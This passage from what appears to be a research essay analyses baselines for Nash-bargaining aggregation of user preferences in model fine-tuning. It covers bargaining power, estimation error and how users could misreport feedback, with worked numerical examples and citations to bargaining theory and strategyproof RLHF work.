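| Worst outcome | Nothing better than the worst available response | Users who mind bad responses least | Braithwaite |
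| Status quo | What a user has now | Users whom the deployed model suits, and the developer who chose it | Buchanan on changing existing rules |

Buchanan appears twice because he treats a first agreement and a later reform differently. In *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, the next chapter of his book, he argues that any proposal for change has to start from the rules people already live under, since no other set exists. He denies that this defends those rules. None of the four baselines matches Gauthier's view, which would require estimating how each user would fare without the others.

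### The threats people really have

A developer who wanted to copy real bargaining power would have to decide whose power to copy. In the running example, the threats available to users, annotators, governments and developers would lead to quite different outcomes.

A user can cancel, but this puts no pressure on other users. Suppose user 1 leaves and gets −1 from having no model, and the developer retunes the model for user 2 alone. The fallback is then worth −1 to user 1 and 4 to user 2, so user 2 has no reason to accept anything except B every time. Leaving does hurt the developer, who loses a subscription. A developer who gives more weight to users likely to cancel is therefore bargaining for itself, even if it presents the result as fairness among users. Users who can switch to a good competing product are in a better position, but that again depends on what they can afford.

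If all annotators stopped giving feedback, fine-tuning on their preferences would stop and the reference policy would remain. Bargaining from that policy gives A 32.5% of the time, so this threat favors people who share user 2's tastes. An annotator who stops alone mostly hurts people with similar preferences, because the developer then learns less about what they want. Annotators who stop also lose their pay.

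Whether users can coordinate makes a large difference. *Threat Equilibria and Fair Settlements in Cooperative Games* extends Nash's idea by letting every group of players choose a joint threat. When players can transfer utility, two axioms determine a settlement closely related to the Shapley value, which gives each player their average contribution as the full group forms one member at a time. A simulation using this approach would have to estimate which of millions of users could organize, and against whom.

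A government can block a model, which leaves everyone with nothing. Copying that threat into the disagreement point would again penalize user 2, even if the government had no opinion about A or B. If a government instead passes a law against particular responses, the developer can exclude policies that break the law from the feasible set without treating the law as a threat.

If bargaining fails, a developer can release whatever model it likes, within the law. A developer that also runs the simulation can therefore get any result by choosing which fallback to announce. If the developer says it would otherwise always give A, user 1's baseline is 4 and the model always gives A. If it says it would give A half the time and C half the time, the users' baselines are 1 and −2 and the model gives A 87.5% of the time. In an ordinary negotiation, the other side could test the developer's claim by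 refusing to agree, but simulated users can't.

### Stability and justice

There is still a serious case for paying attention to power. Buchanan argues that people keep to rules more willingly when their position under them is close to what they could expect from renegotiating. In one example, two people would have 10 and 2 units without any agreement, and they settle on 15 and 7. Later their strengths change, so that each would now have 6 without an agreement. The richer person, fearing that the settlement won't hold, may accept 13 and 9. (Splitting the gains equally from the new fallback would give 11 each, so this is a partial concession.)

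In larger groups, Buchanan expects the problem to show up in enforcement, as whoever enforces the rules grows reluctant to defend a division so far from the balance of power. The equivalent for AI would be a carefully balanced model that helps nobody because its users leave for a competitor or a government replaces it with its own preferred rules.

But stability requires much less than using power as the baseline. If a competitor's model is worth 3 points to user 1, a floor of 3 points is enough to keep them. Using the competitor's model as the baseline would give user 1 more than 3 points, but they already have no reason to leave at 3.

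Threats to cause harm have an even weaker claim. Once the developer has chosen a policy, a user who would lose by carrying out a threat has no reason to do so, unless they have bound themselves in advance. But Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in repeated games than in Nash's one-off setting. Governments and large customers deal with the same developers for years, so a developer may sometimes have to take their threats seriously, but few individual users are in that position.

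Rewarding threats also encourages people to acquire them. In the earlier table, a threat was worth one point to its maker. If it cost half a point to acquire, each user would want one. Once both had one, the model would behave exactly as before and each user would be half a point poorer. Buchanan's islanders make their first agreement in order to stop this kind of waste, and a bargaining rule that pays for the capacity to do harm would start it again. (Users could also pretend to mind a breakdown less than they do.)

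An agreement that copies the balance of power may not even be stable, because that balance shifts with market share, elections and new competitors, and the model's behavior would have to shift with it. Gauthier uses a story to make a related point, that an agreement whose terms come from a threat lasts only as long as the threat. In the story, masters offer to free their slaves in return for continued service, but once the masters have given up coercion, the former slaves have no reason to keep serving.

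On the other hand, a developer could spend years disregarding a few thousand users with unusual tastes and no alternative product without anything breaking down. Stability is therefore no reason to treat them better, and a developer who cares about them needs a reason that doesn't depend on what they could do in return. Rawls argues that people in an unjust practice know that some of them are being forced to accept what others would concede is unjust, and that this damages relations between them whether or not anyone rebels.

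For a simulated bargain, the argument from justice seems stronger when a party's fallback is to harm others, while the argument from stability seems stronger when the fallback is to leave. A developer can respect both by giving each party at least what it could realistically get elsewhere and giving no weight to anyone's capacity for harm. If a government or a large customer still forces a change, the developer can concede openly, without recalculating the bargain to make the change look fair. Buchanan expects people to be tempted to do the opposite, because those who hold more than they could defend often support reform out of self-interest but argue for it in the language of justice.

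## Can the baseline be estimated and protected from false reports?

After choosing a fair baseline, a developer must estimate its value to each user. This requires knowing how often the baseline gives each response and how the user scores those responses. The developer can usually work out the frequencies, but the scores depend on what users say, and users may answer carelessly, or dishonestly if they know what their answers are for.

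### What the developer has to measure

| Baseline | What the developer needs besides the reward models | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | Responses sampled from a saved model | Keeping the saved model |
| Uniform policy | A list of responses for every prompt | Agreeing on the list |
| Worst outcome | A search for each user's lowest-scoring response | Scores are least reliable there |
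| Status quo | Responses from the deployed model, and records of the prompts each user sends | People who have left are missing from the records |

The reference policy is the easiest baseline to measure because the reward model does the scoring, so nobody has to label new responses. Suppose a user's scores have a standard deviation of 2 points. If the developer scores 100 responses from the new model and 100 from the reference policy, the standard error of the estimated gain is about 0.28. With 3,200 responses from each, it falls to 0.05.

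The developer can sample the deployed model in the same way, but only while it still has a working copy. It can then weight the results by how often each user sends each kind of prompt, using usage records. If the deployed model is worth 3 points on a user's coding prompts and 1 on their writing prompts, and 80% of their prompts are about coding, that user's baseline is 2.6, compared with 2 for an even mix. Usage records can make the deployed model look better than it is, because users it served badly may have left, and those who stayed may have stopped asking for things it does badly.

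For the uniform policy, the hard part is drawing up the list, which reworded copies can distort. The developer then only has to average the scores, and independent errors partly cancel in an average. If ten scores each have an independent error of about 1 point, their average is off by only about 0.3.

A search for the worst outcome does the reverse, because it tends to pick a score with a large downward error. Suppose 100 responses are all worth −4 to a user, and the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest estimate will be about −6.5 on average. With ten responses it would be −5.5, and with 1,000 it would be −7.2, so the baseline keeps falling as the search covers more responses, even if none of them is actually worse. In the running example, if only user 2's scores had such errors, ten responses as bad as C would raise the probability of A from 75% to about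 94%.

Comparisons also give very little information about how bad a bad response is. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a user who scores an ordinary response at 0 and a bad one at −4 picks the bad one about once in 56 comparisons. At −6, the user picks it about once in 400, and at −12, about once in 160,000. Lowering user 2's worst score from −4 to −6 was enough to remove B from the model's answers entirely, but the 57 choices per person in the Community Alignment data are too few to distinguish those two scores reliably. Asking people to compare bad responses with one another would help, because comparisons are more informative when the scores are closer, but many people would have to read many bad responses.

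A theoretical result in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) suggests the same problem. The paper's error bound for a policy grows with the distance between the policy's features and the differences that annotators have compared. If the pairs they compared typically differed by 0.1 units of rudeness, the bound is 20 times as large for a difference of 2 units. On this evidence, the worst-outcome baseline is the hardest of the four to estimate.

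### When the gain is small

With the status quo as the baseline, each user in the running example gains 0.5 points, so each has a weight of 1/0.5 = 2. If the developer's estimate of d_1 is off by up to 0.3, user 1's estimated gain can be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, and the corresponding weight from 5 down to 1.25.

Overestimating the baseline by 0.3 adds 3 to the weight, while underestimating it by 0.3 subtracts only 0.75. If both errors are equally likely, the average weight is about 3.1 instead of 2, so random error alone tends to raise the weight of users whose baselines the developer has measured badly.

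The final policy moves less than these weights suggest, because user 1's gain grows as training shifts toward A, which shrinks the weight again. Overestimating d_1 by 0.3 raises the probability of A from 87.5% to 91.25%. Nakamura (2023), in *Characterizing the Nash bargaining solution with continuity and almost no individual rationality*, treats this kind of stability as an axiom, reasoning that people know only roughly what they are bargaining over. Under this axiom, a small enough change in the disagreement point has only a small effect on the outcome. The Nash rule satisfies the axiom, and Nakamura shows that the axiom can replace Nash's efficiency assumption if at least one party gains something in at least one bargaining problem.

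But the errors may have to be very small. In this example, the two users have only 1 point to share. If the developer overestimates both baselines by 0.6, the estimates add up to 4.2, which is more than any policy can deliver, so the calculation will show no possible agreement even though one exists. And if the model has to settle on a single response, a tiny error can change which one it chooses.

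An error in the reward model itself can shrink along with the gain. If user 1's score for C is one point too high, the status quo baseline is 0.1 too high, because the deployed model gives C 10% of the time. That is 20% of the gain of 0.5. The worst-outcome baseline is a full point too high, but the gain there is 5, so the error is again 20%. The smaller gain is therefore no more fragile in this case. The dangerous errors are those that don't shrink with the gain, such as sampling noise, a wrong mix of prompts, or a baseline estimated separately.

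### Confidence bounds and minimum gains

A cautious developer could use the low end of a confidence interval for each user's gain, much as Zhong and colleagues do. If the low end is 0.3 below the estimate, an estimated gain of 0.5 becomes 0.2 and the user's weight rises from 2 to 5. This is the same as raising the user's baseline by 0.3.

In the running example, equal margins for both users would cancel out. But if user 1 has answered few comparisons and has a margin of 0.6, while user 2 has a margin of 0.1, the probability of A rises by about 6 percentage points. Users would therefore benefit from answering fewer questions or answering them inconsistently. Using the high end of the interval has the opposite bias. User 1's weight falls to 1.25 in the original example, and a user with poor data may get less than their true baseline.

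The developer could instead set a minimum gain and treat any smaller gain as equal to it when calculating the weights. A minimum of 0.5 caps every weight at 2. The cap makes training steadier, but it can break the guarantee that nobody ends up below the baseline. Suppose user 1 starts at the baseline, user 2 starts 0.4 points above it, and each point user 2 gives up is worth 3 points to user 1. The Nash rule takes 0.2 points from user 2, which leaves user 1 0.6 points above the baseline and user 2 0.2 points above it. With the cap, the rule takes 0.5 points from user 2, which leaves user 1 1.5 points above the baseline and user 2 0.1 points below it.

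A minimum of 0.5 points also means different things to users whose rewards are on different scales, so the rule is no longer scale-invariant. Setting the minimum as a fraction of each user's possible gain would fix that, but the developer would then have to estimate the possible gain too. If the error comes from sampling, taking more samples is better than using either kind of minimum, and it introduces no bias.

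### Agreeing before the baseline is known

Another option is to bargain from the average of the possible baselines without waiting to learn which is correct. Thomson and Chun (1990), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Disagreement Points*, studied negotiators in this position. One condition from this line of work is disagreement point concavity. As Bossert and Peters (1999), in *Efficient Solutions to Bargaining Problems with Uncertain Disagreement Points*, explain it, nobody should prefer waiting for the uncertainty to clear over settling immediately on the basis of expected payoffs. If the disagreement point is equally likely to be d or d′, and F_i is the payoff that the rule gives party i, this means

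F_i((d + d′)/2) ≥ (F_i(d) + F_i(d′))/2

The case for settling early is that both parties can avoid a gamble before either knows whom it will favor. In the running example, the probability of A changes in proportion to the baselines, so the two sides of the formula are equal and waiting neither helps nor hurts anyone on average.

The Nash rule doesn't always meet the condition, though. Suppose the model can also give a compromise response worth 3 points to each user. User 2's baseline is 0, and user 1's is equally likely to be 1 or 3.

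| When the users settle | User 1's baseline | Rewards of users 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| After learning that it is 1 | 1 | 3.00 and 3.00 |
| After learning that it is 3 | 3 | 3.50 and 1.50 |
| Average from waiting | – | 3.25 and 2.25 |
| Immediately, on the average baseline | 2 | 3.00 and 3.00 |

Settling early gives more total reward, but user 1 would rather wait. The egalitarian rule always meets the condition, but it requires comparable units. In *Axioms concerning uncertain disagreement points in 2-person bargaining problems*, Chun (2021) starts from other axioms about uncertainty and finds a family of rules that includes both the Nash and egalitarian rules.

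Bossert and Peters study people who judge an uncertain bargain by their smallest possible gain. In the example with the compromise response, suppose the baselines are either 1 and 0 or 0 and 1. The Nash rule picks the compromise in both cases, which gives each user 3 points and a smallest possible gain of 2. The egalitarian rule gives 3.25 points to whichever user has the higher baseline and 2.25 to the other, so each user is guaranteed a gain of 2.25. But each user's average reward across the two cases falls from 3 to 2.75.

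People who dislike risk also do worse when their fallback is uncertain. Lippman and McCardle (2012) prove this for the Nash rule in *Embedded Nash Bargaining* and illustrate it with a simpler kind of negotiation, over a $1 million lawsuit. The more cautious side would get $405,000 on average from a trial, before costs, but settles for about $112,000 to avoid the gamble if the other side makes all the offers.

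Penalizing users this way would be hard to justify when the uncertainty comes from the developer's own poor data. Averaging the possible baselines avoids the penalty, but the argument for settling early assumes the parties share their uncertainty. A user often knows how much they like the current model even if the developer doesn't. Someone whose true baseline is 3 has no reason to accept a bargain based on 2 just because the developer can't tell the difference.

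### How a false report works

Suppose user 2's true score for C is −4, but they answer comparisons as if it were −2. Both users still prefer A and B to C, so the efficient policies stay the same. Only d_2 changes, rising by 2 points times the weight the baseline puts on C. The probability of A falls by one-eighth of that increase.

| Baseline | Weight on C | Probability of A, honest report | Probability of A, false report | Fall | User 2's true reward |
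|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst outcome | 1 | 0.750 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 1.00 to 2.00 |
| Uniform policy | 1/3 | 0.583 | 0.500 | 0.083 | 1.67 to 2.00 |
| Reference policy | 0.3 | 0.325 | 0.250 | 0.075 | 2.70 to 3.00 |
| Status quo | 0.1 | 0.875 | 0.850 | 0.025 | 0.50 to 0.60 |

User 2 gains by pretending to mind the bad outcome less. Rawls objected to the same advantage in the musicians' case, though there the difference in preferences was real. The lie is easy because it changes few answers. An honest user 2 would pick C over A in about 2 of 100 comparisons, and reaching the false score requires picking it in about 12. The ten extra answers look like carelessness, but they double user 2's reward under the worst-outcome baseline.

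The order of the rows belongs to this example. If the list had ten responses, the uniform policy would put a weight of only 0.1 on C. If the deployed model gave C half the time, the status quo would be more exposed than the uniform policy. What holds more generally is that a baseline is vulnerable to lies about the responses it gives often and the chosen policy gives rarely. The worst-outcome baseline is the extreme case, because it rests entirely on one response for each user. (Even there, the lie has a limit. Once user 2 claims to like C better than A, A becomes the worst response, and further exaggeration about C does nothing. The probability of A can't fall below 25% this way.)

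Asking users for their baselines directly would be worse. Thomson's monotonicity result means that a user never loses by having a higher baseline, as long as an agreement is still possible. If User 1 claimed that the deployed model was worth 3.9 points instead of 3, the model would give A almost 99% of the time. Lahiri (1990), in *Threat Bargaining Games with Incomplete Information and Nash Solution*, asks when honest reports of disagreement payoffs would be an equilibrium. A developer can avoid direct claims by calculating each baseline from comparisons. The developer can also take the baseline's response frequencies from the model itself, where users can't falsify them.

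The developer could go further and estimate user 2's opinion of C from other people with similar tastes. User 2's own answers would then have no effect on d_2. But a group could still coordinate false reports, and anyone with an unusual view of C would get the wrong baseline.

Even when the baseline is protected, a user can gain under the Nash rule by misreporting how much a response is worth to them. Suppose both baselines are fixed at zero and the compromise response is again worth 3 points to each user. With honest reports, the model always gives the compromise. If user 1 claims that the compromise is worth only 1 point, the model gives A a third of the time, which raises user 1's true reward to 3.33 and cuts user 2's to 2.

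Kıbrıs gives a similar example from the tariff negotiation. A candidate country whose true payoff from a tariff t is √t would get a tariff of 0.33 by reporting honestly, but could get 0.50 by claiming that its payoff is t. In doing so, the country would be denying that a moderate tariff is nearly as good for it as a high one. Kıbrıs also reports Crawford and Varian's general result that when everyone knows which outcomes each side prefers, each side does best under the Nash rule by claiming as little aversion to risk as possible, whatever the other side does.

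### The cost of truthfulness

A rule is strategyproof if no user can do better by misreporting their preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues study strategyproofness for human feedback. In their setting, k users each label a fixed set of comparisons, and each may answer as if they had different preferences. The developer then looks for the policy with the highest average reward. The users have the same reason to lie as they would in a Nash bargain, although this setting has no disagreement point.

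In one of their examples, two features describe each response. Labeler 1 cares only about the first feature and labeler 2 only about the second. Response a has half a unit of each, and response b has three-quarters of a unit of the first and none of the second. With honest labels, a wins because it has the higher total reward, and labeler 1 gets 0.5. If labeler 1 pretends to dislike the second feature, b wins and labeler 1 gets 0.75. They show that the sum-of-rewards version of the method by Zhong and colleagues can fail this way. Zhong and colleagues state that their guarantees assume honest feedback. A method that maximizes the reward of the worst-off person fails too.

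A single liar can do much more damage than this. Suppose one response is nearly worthless to everyone but has a lot of a feature that nobody cares about. A labeler who benefits slightly from that response can claim to love the feature, and the total then favors a response that leaves everybody else with nothing. Scale invariance would block the crudest version of this trick, where a user multiplies all their scores, but it doesn't block lies about how one response compares with another, as user 2's lie about C shows.

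Kleine Buening and colleagues then prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method (one where nobody can gain by lying) achieves at most about 1/k of the best possible total reward, where k is the number of people. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, which says that a strategyproof rule must be a random mixture of rules that let one person decide and rules that choose between two fixed options. For example, 100 people might each have a different favorite that nobody else likes, while all liking the same second choice almost as much. If one person chosen at random decides, the second choice is never picked, and the group gets about 1% of the reward it could have had.

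That is a worst case, and typical losses may be far smaller. In the earlier example with two prompts, a random dictator keeps reports honest but gives each user 1.25 points, 37.5% less than the 2 points from a Nash bargain over both prompts. The users lose those points because they can't trade without revealing which prompt matters more to them, and a rule that uses that information gives them a reason to distort it.

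According to Wojtowicz and colleagues, a rule is strategyproof exactly when each user, in effect, gets their favorite item from a menu that their own report can't change. The Nash rule doesn't meet this condition. Under the worst-outcome baseline, user 2 can move the probability of A anywhere from 25% to 75% by changing what they report about C. An honest report gives 75%, which is the worst of these for user 2. One family of strategyproof rules holds a vote between each pair of responses and counts only which one each person prefers. Users then gain nothing by exaggerating, but the developer can't learn how much they care.

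Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a compromise. Their method estimates how much each person values each feature, with a confidence interval, and takes each feature's median across people. It then picks the policy that does best under the least favorable medians that fit the data. The best policy depends only on whether each median is positive or negative, so someone who wants more formality gains nothing by exaggerating. If the median for formality is positive, the model is already as formal as it can be. If the median is negative despite their honest answer, a stronger claim doesn't change it. Understating their preference could only hurt them. Honesty would therefore be the best strategy if the developer knew everyone's reports exactly.

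With estimates, a person can still gain a little by lying. The bound on this gain is roughly proportional to the square root of the ratio of features to comparisons. That square root is about 0.10 for the kidney data described earlier (5 features and 480 choices per person), but 0.51 for the Community Alignment data (15 features and 57 choices). The bound holds only if each person's comparisons cover every policy that a lie might bring about, not just the best one.

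Two of the method's assumptions make it hard to use as a replacement for bargaining. The first is that the developer can adjust each of the model's features independently, for example by making answers longer without making them more formal. The probabilities of A, B and C can't be adjusted this way, because raising one lowers the others. The second is that the median is close to the average when there are many people, which the method needs to guarantee near-optimal total reward. This can fail if a minority cares much more than the majority. If 60% of people value a feature at −1 and 40% value it at 3, the average is 0.6 but the median is −1, however many people there are.

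How much false reports matter depends on who makes them. One user among millions can hardly affect a model, so most people have little reason to lie, but organized groups and anyone who can create fake accounts have more. In the example with 60 users who prefer formal answers and 40 who prefer casual ones, adding ten fake accounts on the casual side would raise the share of casual answers from 40% to 45% under a Nash rule with a baseline of zero. Cai and colleagues describe other work that uses game theory to encourage truthful reports, but some of these schemes rely on paying people to be honest, which is often impractical for ordinary users.

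### Testing the baselines on the same people

These calculations would be more convincing with real people's preferences instead of two invented users. A developer could estimate reward models for a few thousand people, compute all four baselines for each person, and find the Nash policy for each baseline. It could then repeat the process with random halves of each person's comparisons to see how far estimation error moves each policy. To see how much a group would gain by lying, it could change a few of that group's answers, recompute each policy, and score the result using the group's original answers.

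The Community Alignment data that Wojtowicz and colleagues used would be a reasonable place to start, but their tests use only two responses at a time. That excludes a response like C, which everyone dislikes, and reduces the uniform policy to a coin flip. A proper comparison needs longer lists that include some deliberately bad responses, as well as how often a reference policy and a deployed model would give each one.
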